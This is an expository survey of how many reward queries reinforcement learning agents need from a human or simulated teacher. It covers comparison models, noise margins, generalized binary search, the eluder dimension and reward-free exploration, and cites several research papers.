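# How many reward queries reinforcement learning needs, and which ones to ask

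## What a reward query is and how queries are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. In computer games, the software already keeps a score that can serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so a person has to judge what the agent did. A reward query is a request for one such judgment, and the teacher is whoever answers it. Answering queries takes time and money, so researchers have tried to establish how few an agent needs to behave almost as well as possible, and which ones to ask. The same question arises when a formula exists but takes a long time to evaluate, which is the case covered in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement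 Learning* (2022).

### The environment as a Markov decision process

Most of the theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process. This process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward function r that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the agent takes H steps, where H is called the horizon, and then starts over.

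A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following it for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and V(π) is the average return of π. When there is no fixed horizon, authors usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1 so that the sum stays finite. A policy π is ε-optimal if V(π⋆) − V(π) ≤ ε, where π⋆ is the best policy. Because learning involves randomness, theorems guarantee an ε-optimal policy only with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ that the user picks.

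*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A robot moves through a grid with walls, gathering food for a person. The grid holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has time for four moves, so H is 4. The state is the robot's square and the food it has picked up, the actions are the moves, and the reward for a move is whatever the person thinks the food on the new square is worth. Even with a perfect map, the robot may not know which route is best, because it does not know what the person likes. It can ask the person to rate the foods.

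### Environment steps and reward queries

An environment step is one action taken in the world or in a simulator, and a reward query is one judgment from the teacher. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward after every step, so a person supplying those rewards would have to answer one query per step. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, call that query rate unacceptable for large problems. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, count steps and queries separately because human workers supply the comparisons, while the agent produces trajectories by itself, and the comparisons are often more expensive.

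The robot takes steps to learn where its actions lead and makes queries to learn what the results are worth. If the grid grows to a thousand squares with slippery floors but still holds four kinds of food, the robot needs far more steps to learn its way around but still has only four values to ask about. If the grid stays small but every square holds a different food, the robot learns the map quickly but has many values to ask about. A bound on the number of steps therefore doesn't bound the number of queries, or vice versa. In a small simulated environment with a noisy simulated teacher, Kong and Yang's method needed about 2,000 environment steps but only about 150 queries to come within 0.01 of the best return.

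The gap between the two counts also depends on the algorithm. With a simulator that can start from any state, Xu and colleagues' learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² steps and H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Both counts grow with the size of the environment and quadruple when ε is halved. The method finds the best action in each state through a separate series of comparisons, so an extra state requires extra queries even if its reward resembles that of its neighbors. Kong and Yang instead fit a single function to the teacher's answers across all states, and their query count depends on the complexity of that function, measured by its eluder dimension (roughly, how many answers can still come as a surprise).

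### Three kinds of query

In the simplest kind of reward query, a teacher labels one state-action pair. Kong and Yang's teacher answers "good" or "bad", with some chance of error. They define the correct label as the one the teacher gives more than half the time, and the noise margin as how far the probability of that label exceeds one half.

A second kind asks for a rating of a whole trajectory, such as one number for the complete basket of food, with no indication of which item earned it. The third shows the teacher two trajectories, or two short clips from them, and asks which is better. Comparisons have become common because people find them easier. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that when the machine has many joints and a body unlike ours, it is hard to tell whether a single state-action pair is good, and more natural to rank whole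 behaviors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

To turn comparisons into rewards one needs an assumption about how the teacher chooses. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. If trajectories 1 and 2 have returns R₁ and R₂, the teacher prefers the first with probability

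exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If two trajectories have equal returns, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose return is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every reward does not change preferences between trajectories of equal length. These comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward, but the best policy does not depend on it. People also make mistakes when the difference is large, which the formula treats as very unlikely, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random.

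A comparison shows which of two trajectories earned more reward but not how much more, which can mislead. Xu and colleagues compare a policy that earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing with one that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a teacher who never errs prefers its trajectory in only 10% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry teacher errs more often when the gap is small, so its answers carry information about the size of the gap that error-free answers lack. It is nearly indifferent between 0 and 0.01 but fairly decided between 1 and 0.01, so it prefers the first policy's trajectory about 52% of the time.

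Queries of different kinds are thus not equally useful, and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap can be exponential. The paper constructs a problem with two steps per episode, transitions that the learner already knows, and a reward that depends on d unknown parameters through a generalized linear function. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms find an ε-optimal policy in roughly d²/ε² episodes. With only one rating per trajectory, every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d. Because the transitions are known, the difficulty comes entirely from the form of the feedback. This is a worst case. The paper also gives an algorithm for trajectory ratings, and an extension to comparisons, that need only polynomially many episodes when a modest set of state distributions covers everything the policies can reach.

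The trade-off is milder in practice. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and they settled on clips of one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair.

### Pools, streams, batches

In pool-based querying, the agent first collects a fixed set of states or trajectories and then chooses which ones to ask about. In stream-based querying, candidates arrive one at a time, and the algorithm decides whether to ask about each one as it arrives. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) uses stream-based querying. Each round produces a pair of trajectories, and the algorithm requests a comparison only if its uncertainty about the answer exceeds a threshold.

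Methods also differ in when they ask their queries. An adaptive method, such as that of Lindner and colleagues, waits for each answer before choosing the next query. A batch method sends all its queries at once. Kong and Yang can do this because their selection rule depends only on which pairs are already on the list, not on their labels, so the list is complete before the teacher sees the first pair. This is convenient for a human teacher, who doesn't have to wait while a model retrains. Many systems fall in between. For example, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) holds repeated sessions with a set number of comparisons in each and trains the agent between sessions.

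Asking all the queries early is risky if the pool is poor. When Christiano and colleagues drew all their queries from the beginning of training, the learned reward covered only the situations that an unskilled agent gets into. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. A batch can work only if the agent has already visited the states that good policies will reach. Kong and Yang ensure this with reward-free exploration, in which the agent gathers data about the environment before any reward exists.

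### What the learner has to achieve

Query bounds are stated for one of two goals. The first is to end training with an ε-optimal policy, regardless of how the agent performs during training. The query complexity is then the number of queries that is sufficient (for an upper bound) or necessary (for a lower bound) to find such a policy.

The other goal is low regret. Regret is the total return the agent loses over all rounds of learning by not following the best policy from the start. Wu and Sun run two policies in each round, so they add up the shortfall V(π⋆) − V(π) for both, and they separately count the rounds in which the algorithm makes a query. A robot that spends a thousand episodes fetching food nobody likes, and then has an excellent policy, meets the first goal but has high regret. Those bad episodes hardly matter in a simulator, but they do matter if the robot is serving real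 customers. Low regret is the stronger requirement, because a policy drawn at random from a low-regret run is close to optimal on average.

An older formulation, from *Active Reinforcement Learning* by Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020, first appeared at a workshop in 2016), subtracts a query cost c from the agent's return each time it looks at a reward. Rewards it does not look at still count towards its return, as *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) stresses, so the agent cannot avoid a bad result by not asking. If c is large compared with the returns at stake, the agent should never ask and should rely on what it already believes. If c is tiny, it should always ask. In between, it has to weigh c against the long-term value of an answer, and Krueger and colleagues note that computing this value is intractable even for multi-armed bandits, which are problems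 with a single state and a handful of options. The bounds of Xu, Kong, Wu and their co-authors instead count queries without assigning them a cost.

### Choosing what to ask

Active learning methods choose their own training examples. Some labels are more useful than others, so these methods usually request labels for the examples about which the current model is most uncertain. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classifies choosing which trajectories to show a person as active learning. In reinforcement learning, though, Kong and Yang point out that the agent may be unable to reach the most informative state.

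A method has to represent its uncertainty to act on it, and a Bayesian reward model does this with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The distribution starts as a prior, and each answer raises the probability of the reward functions under which that answer was likely. The robot might start by assigning equal probability to the person enjoying pears and disliking them, then raise one of those probabilities after a rating.

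Information gain is how much observing one quantity, such as the answer to a query, is expected to reduce uncertainty about another. Formally, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the two quantities and the product of their separate distributions, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. For the pear, a teacher who never errs supplies one bit, and a teacher who is right 80% of the time supplies about 0.28 bits. Information gain also depends on which quantity we want to learn about. Lindner and colleagues measure information about the difference in return between promising policies, so by their measure a rating of the cherry provides no information if every promising policy picks it up.

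### Where the question came from

Interest in counting queries grew out of experiments that needed surprisingly few. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents for Atari video games without access to the true reward. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the reward from human comparisons while the agent trained on the model's predictions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added recordings of human play, available from the start, to the comparisons people made during training. Lee and colleagues then let the agent explore without reward before the first query, and relabeled all its past experience whenever the reward model changed.

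| Work | Task | Comparisons | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robotics, per task | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari, per game | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | The authors |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | Simulated |
| Lee and colleagues | New behaviors, including a backflip | 50 to 200 | The authors |

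The Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so the contractors saw at most 0.55% of the agent's experience. This fits the "less than 1%" in one version of the abstract of Christiano and colleagues' paper, though the conference version gives about 0.1%. For the tasks of Lee and colleagues, Kong and Yang give a figure of 100 to 1,000 queries for about a million steps.

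Counts from simulated teachers somewhat understate the number of queries humans would need to answer. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where the humans did better. The rules for choosing queries were also crude. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors and asked about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based selection helped on a four-legged robot but not on two simpler ones.

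Theory lagged behind the experiments. Xu and colleagues described their 2020 paper as the first finite-time analysis of reinforcement learning from preferences. The only earlier guarantee they knew of was asymptotic, meaning that it described behavior as the number of steps goes to infinity, and the time before it applied could be exponential in the horizon. Kong and Yang similarly objected that none of the experimental papers on active reward learning gave a finite bound on queries. Someone who read in 2017 that 700 comparisons had been enough for a simulated robot had no theorem for calculating how many would be needed with a less reliable teacher or a smaller ε.

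## What sets the number of queries: teacher noise and the complexity of the reward

Suppose first that the teacher never errs. A learner has a list of 1,000 candidate reward functions, knows that one of them is correct, and asks yes/no questions. Nine answers can form only 2⁹ = 512 different patterns, so at least two candidates share a pattern and the learner cannot tell them apart. Any strategy therefore needs at least ten queries in the worst case, and N candidates need at least log₂ N. Questions with more possible answers lower this minimum. With five possible answers per question, 1,000 candidates need at least five queries.

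A learner may need fewer queries if it only has to find a good policy. The robot gathering food does not have to learn whether the person likes cherries slightly more than pears or much more if the best route is the same either way. If the 1,000 candidates lead to only 12 different optimal policies, the counting argument requires four yes/no answers instead of ten. If an ε-optimal policy is good enough, even more candidates can share the same policy.

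Counting gives only a lower bound, and a learner can reach it only if some questions split the candidates evenly. Take a corridor of 999 squares in which every square beyond some unknown point is good. Including the case where no square is good, there are 1,000 candidates. The learner can halve the candidates with each query by asking about the middle of the squares still in doubt, so it finishes in ten queries. Suppose instead that at most one of the 999 squares is good. There are again 1,000 candidates, but each "bad" answer eliminates only one, so an unlucky learner has to ask about all 999 squares.

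### Generalized binary search

Generalized binary search extends the corridor strategy to candidates that have no natural order. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate and asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly between the possible answers. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) applies this method to inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner infers the reward from an expert's behavior. The teacher names the best action in a state instead of judging a reward, so the questions are not reward queries, but the same counting applies.

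The method draws a finite list of candidate reward functions from a prior and computes the optimal policy for each. If two candidates make the same actions optimal in every state, it can drop one and add its probability to the other. For each state, it then finds the action whose supporting candidates have the highest total probability, w. The state's score is 2w − 1, which equals 1 when all candidates agree and falls as they disagree more. The learner asks the teacher for the best action in the state with the lowest score. It then multiplies the probability of every candidate that recommended the teacher's action by the assumed rate of correct answers, multiplies the rest by the assumed rate of each wrong answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

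Melo and Lopes prove that after t answers the most probable of N candidates is wrong with probability at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ. To bring this below δ, it is enough to ask

t ≥ (1/λ) · ln(N/δ)

queries. The rate λ depends on the teacher's accuracy and on how well the available states separate the candidates. It is below 1/4 even if the teacher never errs, so for 1,000 candidates and δ = 5% the formula gives about 40 queries at best. That is several times the counting minimum, but it grows just as slowly: a million candidates need about 67. For a teacher who picks the right one of five actions 80% of the time, and a learner that cautiously assumes 60%, the figure for 1,000 candidates is about 95 at best.

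The theorem has demanding conditions. The true reward must be on the list, each candidate must have exactly one best action per state, and the learner must overestimate the noise. It must also be possible to get from any group of states to any other in steps that each change the recommendation of only one candidate. This last condition guarantees that an informative query exists even when every state has a clear favorite action. A list of all possible policies fails it. With such a list, an answer in one state gives no information about the others, so choosing queries cleverly gains almost nothing. For example, with 20 states and four actions, there are 4²⁰ policies, over a trillion, and the counting bound is 20 queries, one for each state.

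If several actions can be equally good, λ can drop to zero, and the bound then gives no guarantee. Melo and Lopes recover a weaker guarantee by asking only for one optimal action in each state. They also point out that asking the yes/no question "Is this action optimal here?" restores the stronger result.

In Melo and Lopes's experiments, the list held 500 candidates and always included the true reward, and a simulated teacher was right 90% of the time. The learner needed about 10 queries in a driving domain with 16,875 states and about 20 in a maze with 900 states. The counting minimum is four queries for the driving domain, which has five actions, and five queries for the maze, which has four actions. The number of states evidently mattered less than how the candidates differed. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because its reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so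 many candidates make the same actions optimal in most states. The theorem does not cover these runs, because some states had several optimal actions and the learner knew the exact noise rate, for which the formula gives λ = 0.

### The true reward must be in the class

Most query bounds assume realizability, which means that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. Suppose every candidate on the robot's list scores food by its kind, but the person cares about ripeness. The person's answers about ripe and unripe pears will then conflict, and the learner will treat the conflict as noise. Its probabilities will still concentrate on whichever candidate fits best, so it can become very confident in a wrong reward.

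Kong and Yang assume that the teacher's responses are realizable, meaning that their function class contains f\*, which gives the probability that the teacher answers "good" for each state-action pair z. The class must therefore capture how often the teacher errs on each pair, as well as the correct label. In one of their examples f\* is a linear function of known features, and in another it is logistic.

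### The noise margin and the cost of one label

Now let the teacher make mistakes. Kong and Yang's noise condition is |f\*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every pair z. The simplest remedy is to ask about the same pair n times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, bounds the chance that this fails. For n independent answers coded as 0 or 1, the average falls short of its expected value by Δ or more with probability at most exp(−2nΔ²). If the correct answer has probability at least 1/2 + Δ, the majority can be wrong only when the average falls short by at least that much. To keep the chance of a wrong label below δ, it is therefore enough to ask

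n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

times. Halving the margin quadruples the cost, while a smaller δ costs little: going from a 1% to a 0.1% chance of error raises n by half.

No other way of combining n answers can do much better. Imagine two coins, one showing heads with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2 − Δ. Someone flips one of them n times, and the learner has to say which coin it was. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two coins give to each sequence of flips. Whatever rule the learner uses, its two error probabilities add up to at least the sum of min(P, Q) over all sequences. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at least half the square of the sum of √(PQ). Since the flips are independent, the sum of √(PQ) equals (1 − 4Δ²)^(n/2). The two errors therefore add up to at least ½(1 − 4Δ²)ⁿ, and keeping both below δ requires

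n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / ln(1/(1 − 4Δ²)).

For small Δ the denominator is close to 4Δ², so the lower bound also grows as 1/Δ². For a 0.1% chance of error on one label, the two formulas give:

| Correct answers | Δ | Enough by Hoeffding's inequality | Minimum for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 22 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 39 | 13 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 87 | 32 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 346 | 136 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,382 | 550 |

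The number of answers a majority vote actually needs lies in between. An exact binomial calculation gives 21 at Δ = 0.3 and about 950 at Δ = 0.05. A learner that can stop early needs fewer on average. At Δ = 0.3 it can stop as soon as one option leads by five votes, which takes about eight answers on average. At Δ = 0.05 it needs a lead of 35, which takes about 350. The average still grows roughly as 1/Δ².

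A task with several labels needs a smaller chance of error on each one. If the robot asks whether each of four foods is good, and wants all four labels right with 99.9% probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives 47 answers per food, or 188 in total. If the teacher never erred, four answers would be enough. In Kong and Yang's simulation, with a fixed number of queries, the average error of the learned policy fell as the margin Δ grew, from 0.05 at Δ = 0.02 to 0.02 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 at Δ = 0.1.

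These calculations assume independent answers. A person asked the same question twice will probably remember and repeat their first answer, so 39 answers from one person may be little more informative than one. Asking 39 people gives independent errors but also introduces differences of taste. A learner can instead ask about different pairs with similar features and fit one function to all the answers, as Kong and Yang do.

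The learner rarely knows Δ in advance. In Kong and Yang's method, the learner first guesses Δ = 1/2, runs the whole procedure, and checks whether the fitted probabilities stay far enough from one half on every pair in the pool. If they don't, the learner halves the guess and runs the procedure again. This increases the number of queries by at most a logarithmic factor.

In a comparison, the margin by which the teacher's probability of preferring the better trajectory exceeds one half depends on the two returns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin is about a quarter of the difference in return when that difference is small. If the returns differ by 0.1, the margin is 0.025, and reliably identifying the better trajectory takes about 5,500 repetitions. When the returns are very different, the teacher almost always prefers the better trajectory, so the answers reveal little about how much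 better it is. Wu and Sun account for this with a constant κ, which is at least one divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve. For the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and horizon H, κ = 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H), which is about 57 for a horizon of 4 and over 22,000 for a horizon of 10. Their bounds grow polynomially with κ. If whole-trajectory returns lie between 0 and 1, κ is only about 5, but then the teacher never has a very strong preference.

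### Why real-valued rewards bring back 1/ε²

Every noisy rating makes the estimate of a numerical value more accurate, whereas a good/bad label cannot improve once it is right. ε determines how accurate the estimate has to be. Consider a problem with one state and two actions. Action A is worth 1/2. Action B is worth either 1/2 + 3ε or 1/2 − 3ε, and the teacher rates it 1 with probability equal to its worth and 0 otherwise. An ε-optimal policy must choose B at least two thirds of the time in the first case and at most one third of the time in the second, so the learner has to tell the two cases apart. For a 0.1% chance of error, it needs at least 1,531 ratings at ε = 0.01 and 6,133 at ε = 0.005.

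With good/bad labels and a fixed margin, Kong and Yang avoid these extra queries because the teacher's reliability does not depend on ε. They extend their method to graded rewards 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, where the teacher's average rating determines the correct grade. The query bound has the same form as before, but finer grades increase it because they require a smaller Δ. The average rating must stay more than Δ away from every boundary between grades, and the boundaries are 1/n apart, so Δ must be below 1/(2n). With 11 grades, it must be below 0.05. Representing any reward to within ε requires n of about 1/(2ε), which forces Δ below ε and makes the factor 1/Δ² larger than 1/ε².

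The number of queries also depends on ε again if f\* is near one half for some pairs. Kong and Yang consider a weaker condition that lets a policy meet such pairs, but only rarely. The chance that f\* is within t of one half must be below c·t^q, with q between 0 and 1. At q = 1, their bound for an environment with finitely many states grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. The bound grows faster when q is smaller. This is an upper bound, and a better algorithm might need fewer queries.

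### What repetition cannot repair

Majority voting works only if the correct answer is the more likely one. Suppose a person judges a cleaning robot from photographs and calls a room clean when the dirt is under the rug. If four out of five answers approve of hiding the dirt, a majority vote over 39 answers will produce the wrong label with at least 99.9% probability, and more answers will make the error more likely.

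No algorithm can detect this from the answers, however many queries it makes, because a teacher who overlooks the dirt and a teacher who doesn't mind it respond identically. Kong and Yang count the more likely answer as correct, so their theorems guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal by the teacher's usual judgment, which may not be what the teacher would want on a closer look.

The damage depends on where the mislabeled pairs are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal for the mislabeled reward falls short of the truly best policy by at most the average number of mislabeled pairs visited per episode, summed over the two policies. Mislabeled pairs that neither policy visits are harmless. To correct the others, the learner needs a different kind of information, such as a better view for the teacher or a second teacher with different blind spots.

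Human feedback contains systematic distortions. Melo and Lopes cite a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, who found that people training an agent often give rewards to guide what it does next. A learner that treats such a reward as a judgment of its previous action will make the same mistake every time.

### The eluder dimension

The noise margin determines the cost of one label. How many labels a learner needs depends on how far each one generalizes. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this for a class F of functions. Fix a tolerance α > 0. An input x is α-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in F with

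√[(f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²] ≤ α

also satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ α. In other words, functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs nearly agree on x too, so the earlier answers settle its value. Otherwise, x is α-independent. The α-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance α′ ≥ α, each input is α′-independent of those before it.

With noiseless yes/no labels, the eluder dimension is an upper bound on the number of queries needed. The learner builds a list by adding inputs that are independent of those already on it, until none remain. Any two candidates that agree on the list then agree everywhere, so the labels on the list identify the reward. The eluder dimension cannot be smaller than log₂ N.

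A linear class with one parameter shows how to compute it. Let f(x) = θx, with θ between −1 and 1 and x between 0 and 1. Two such functions differ by wx, where |w| is at most 2. Let S be the sum of the squares of the earlier inputs. The two functions nearly agree on those inputs if |w|√S ≤ α. A new input x is independent if some such w gives |w|x > α, which is possible exactly when x > α/2 and x² > S. Each new input therefore more than doubles S. The inputs can start just above α/2 and cannot exceed 1, so the sequence can have 10 inputs at α = 0.1, 17 at α = 0.01 and 23 at α = 0.001. It can be this long because small inputs determine θ only roughly, and each larger input magnifies the remaining error.

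With d parameters, the learner can go through such a sequence along each axis, so the dimension is at least 10d at α = 0.1. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that for linear functions the dimension is of order d·log(R/α), where R bounds the size of the parameters. The proof of the upper bound tracks the determinant of a matrix built from the inputs so far. Each independent input multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2, but the determinant can grow only polynomially when the inputs are bounded, so the sequence must end.

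The covering number, an older measure of a function class, is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within α of one of them at every input. Ten functions cover the one-parameter linear class at α = 0.1. With d parameters, the covering number is of order (1/α)^d for fixed d, so its logarithm grows with d and log(1/α) in the same way as the eluder dimension. Outside linear classes, the two can differ greatly. The corridor and the single good square each have 1,000 candidates and so a covering number of 1,000, whose base-2 logarithm is about 10, but the eluder dimension of both is 999. The covering number measures how many candidates there are, while the eluder dimension depends on how much an answer about one input reveals about the others. Kong and Yang adjust both measures for scale, and their query bound grows with the square of the larger one divided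 by Δ².

The figure of 999 is far too high for a learner that can search the corridor adaptively, which needs only ten queries, but it is exactly right for a batch method. Two corridor candidates whose good regions start one square apart differ only on that square, so a list of queries written in advance must include all 999. The two examples differ in their star number, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that meets a condition for some reference candidate. For each input in the set, some other candidate must disagree with the reference there and agree with it on the rest of the set. The star number is 2 for the corridor, because moving the edge of the good region in either direction changes the nearest square on that side first. It is 999 for the single good square, where the reference is the candidate with no good square and every other candidate differs from it on exactly one.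 Li and colleagues cite work by Hanneke and Yang that gives tight bounds on the labels needed for pool-based active learning in terms of the star number. Li and colleagues define the eluder dimension against a reference too, and they prove that, for yes/no functions, it is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest corridor hidden in the class.

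### Where the eluder dimension becomes huge

The classes previously known to have a small eluder dimension were essentially those with few inputs and those built from linear functions. Li and colleagues show that parity functions are another example. A parity function returns 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of switches are on in some subset of d switches. The eluder dimension of this class is at most d, but representing the functions as a monotone function of a linear score takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 dimensions. Bounds based on the eluder dimension therefore cover some classes that can't be rewritten as low-dimensional linear models.

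The eluder dimension can be much larger for neural networks. Their standard building block, the ReLU unit, outputs a linear function of its input when that function is positive and zero otherwise. For a single ReLU unit with d inputs, Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at least (R/4α)^(d/2), which is about 9.8 million when R = 1, α = 0.01 and d = 10. Their upper bound for a linear function with the same values is below 600. The proof for the ReLU unit uses the fact that a unit can be zero on the whole sphere of possible inputs except for a small cap. The sphere has room for exponentially many caps that do not contain each other's centers. As in the example with a single good square, a query at the center of one cap reveals nothing about the others.

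Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found an exponential lower bound, of order (1/α)^(d−1). They also prove that the problem itself is hard, so a better measure of complexity would not make it easier. When the reward for each action is the noiseless output of an unknown ReLU unit, any algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly best action needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d−2) samples. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies this number by 256.

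Sharp boundaries can cause trouble as well as kinks. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that classifiers defined by the sign of a linear function already have an infinite eluder dimension in three dimensions. Suppose the good region of a map is everything on one side of an unknown straight line. For any number of points on a circle, some line separates each point from all the others, so a learner that hears "bad" at all the others still cannot tell whether that point is good. Kong and Yang's linear example avoids this problem because the teacher's probability of saying "good" changes gradually across the map. A teacher who was right exactly 80% of the time on both sides of a sharp line would not fit their linear class.

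A larger class of reward functions is more likely to contain the true reward, as realizability requires, but it can also increase the number of queries. Dong and colleagues give an extreme case in which the true reward is linear but the learner searches a class of two-layer neural networks. Their learner follows the common principle of optimism, always trying the action that would be best under the most favorable function still consistent with its data. It needs exponentially many samples because the class always contains another network that gives a high reward to some action the learner has not yet tried. A learner that considered only linear functions would not have this problem.

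These are worst cases, built from rewards that are zero almost everywhere and high in one tiny region. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as their reward model and still trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons per task. A reward model with an exponential eluder dimension can therefore still succeed on such tasks, though bounds based on that dimension don't explain why.

### Weaker measures

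Researchers have responded with measures that stay small for more function classes. Wu and Sun use an ℓ₁ version of the eluder dimension, which replaces the root of the summed squares with the sum of absolute differences. Fewer pairs of functions then count as nearly agreeing on the earlier inputs, so a new input is less likely to count as independent of them. In the one-parameter linear example at α = 0.1, the dimension falls from 10 to 6.

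Dong and colleagues give an algorithm whose guarantee depends on the sequential Rademacher complexity, not on the number of action dimensions. This complexity measures how well functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs when each input may depend on the signs before it. The algorithm is only guaranteed to find an approximate local maximum, a point that no small change improves much, rather than the best policy overall. It also requires rewards without noise. They prove that with noisy rewards, even finding a local maximum can take a number of samples proportional to the dimension, so their result does not carry over to a teacher who errs.

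Two other measures depend on the decision problem as well as the function class. Jin and colleagues' Bellman-eluder dimension covers problems in which either the eluder dimension or an older quantity, the Bellman rank, is small. Li and colleagues report a proof that Foster and colleagues' Decision-Estimation Coefficient is both necessary and sufficient for sample-efficient interactive learning. Both measures were designed to bound the number of rounds of interaction when the learner receives feedback in every round, so they do not measure how much of that feedback the learner could do without.

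## Exploring first and asking afterwards: a bound that does not grow with accuracy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards guide the agent toward high-reward parts of the environment while it learns and determine its final policy. Kong and Yang show that the agent can explore without rewards and query the teacher afterwards. It picks a list of the state-action pairs it has seen, sends the whole list to the teacher, and computes a policy from the answers without going back to the environment. The number of episodes still grows as ε shrinks, but the number of queries does not.

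### Exploring without a reward

In reward-free exploration, the agent interacts with the environment for K episodes without seeing any reward. Someone then reveals a reward function, and the agent must produce an ε-optimal policy for it from the data it already has. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) name costly reward feedback as one reason to work this way.

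Kong and Yang's agent explores using a reward that it computes itself. In an environment with a finite number of states S and episodes of H steps, it counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step, and uses these counts to estimate the transition probabilities. A state-action pair that it has tried m times at a given step gets a bonus with one term proportional to H/√m and another proportional to H²S/m. Before each episode, the agent plans backward from the last step. The value of a pair is its bonus plus the expected value of the next state, capped at the largest return still possible. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value. It therefore seeks out unfamiliar pairs and also familiar ones that lead to unfamiliar states.

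As the counts rise, the bonuses shrink. Because of errors in the transition estimates, a policy planned from the data can lose at most a constant multiple of the total bonus the agent still expects to collect. So exploration can stop when this total is small enough on average.

Exploring without knowing the reward function takes surprisingly few extra episodes. For small ε, Kong and Yang's agent needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² episodes. According to Ridel and Cohen, the minimum for a single known reward function is of order H³SA/ε², so the two differ only by a factor of H and logarithms. The agent needs so few because the task is fixed before exploration starts, even though the agent doesn't know it. Ridel and Cohen prove that an agent that must be ready for every possible reward function needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, which in an environment with 100 states is 100 times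 as many as for one known reward.

### Choosing the list

The exploration data contain K state-action pairs for each step of the episode, and these form the pool. The reward may differ from step to step, so the learner builds a separate list for each of the H steps. It considers a class F of possible teacher models. Each model f in F gives the probability f(z) that the teacher calls pair z "good".

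The learner adds one pair at a time. It looks for the pair on which plausible teacher models disagree most. The disagreement at z is

b(z) = the largest value of |f(z) − f′(z)|

over all f and f′ in F for which the root of the summed squares of f(x) − f′(x), taken over the pairs x already on the list, is at most β. The tolerance β allows for noise in the answers, and β² is of order dim(F) up to logarithms. Here dim(F) is the larger of the scaled eluder dimension and the scaled logarithm of the covering number. After N picks, the teacher labels the whole list. The learner fits a model by least squares and rounds it to a nearby member of a finite set of models. It then calls a pair good if the rounded model gives it a value above one half. Kong and Yang believe that a finer analysis could do without the rounding, which they use to keep the number of possible reward functions finite.

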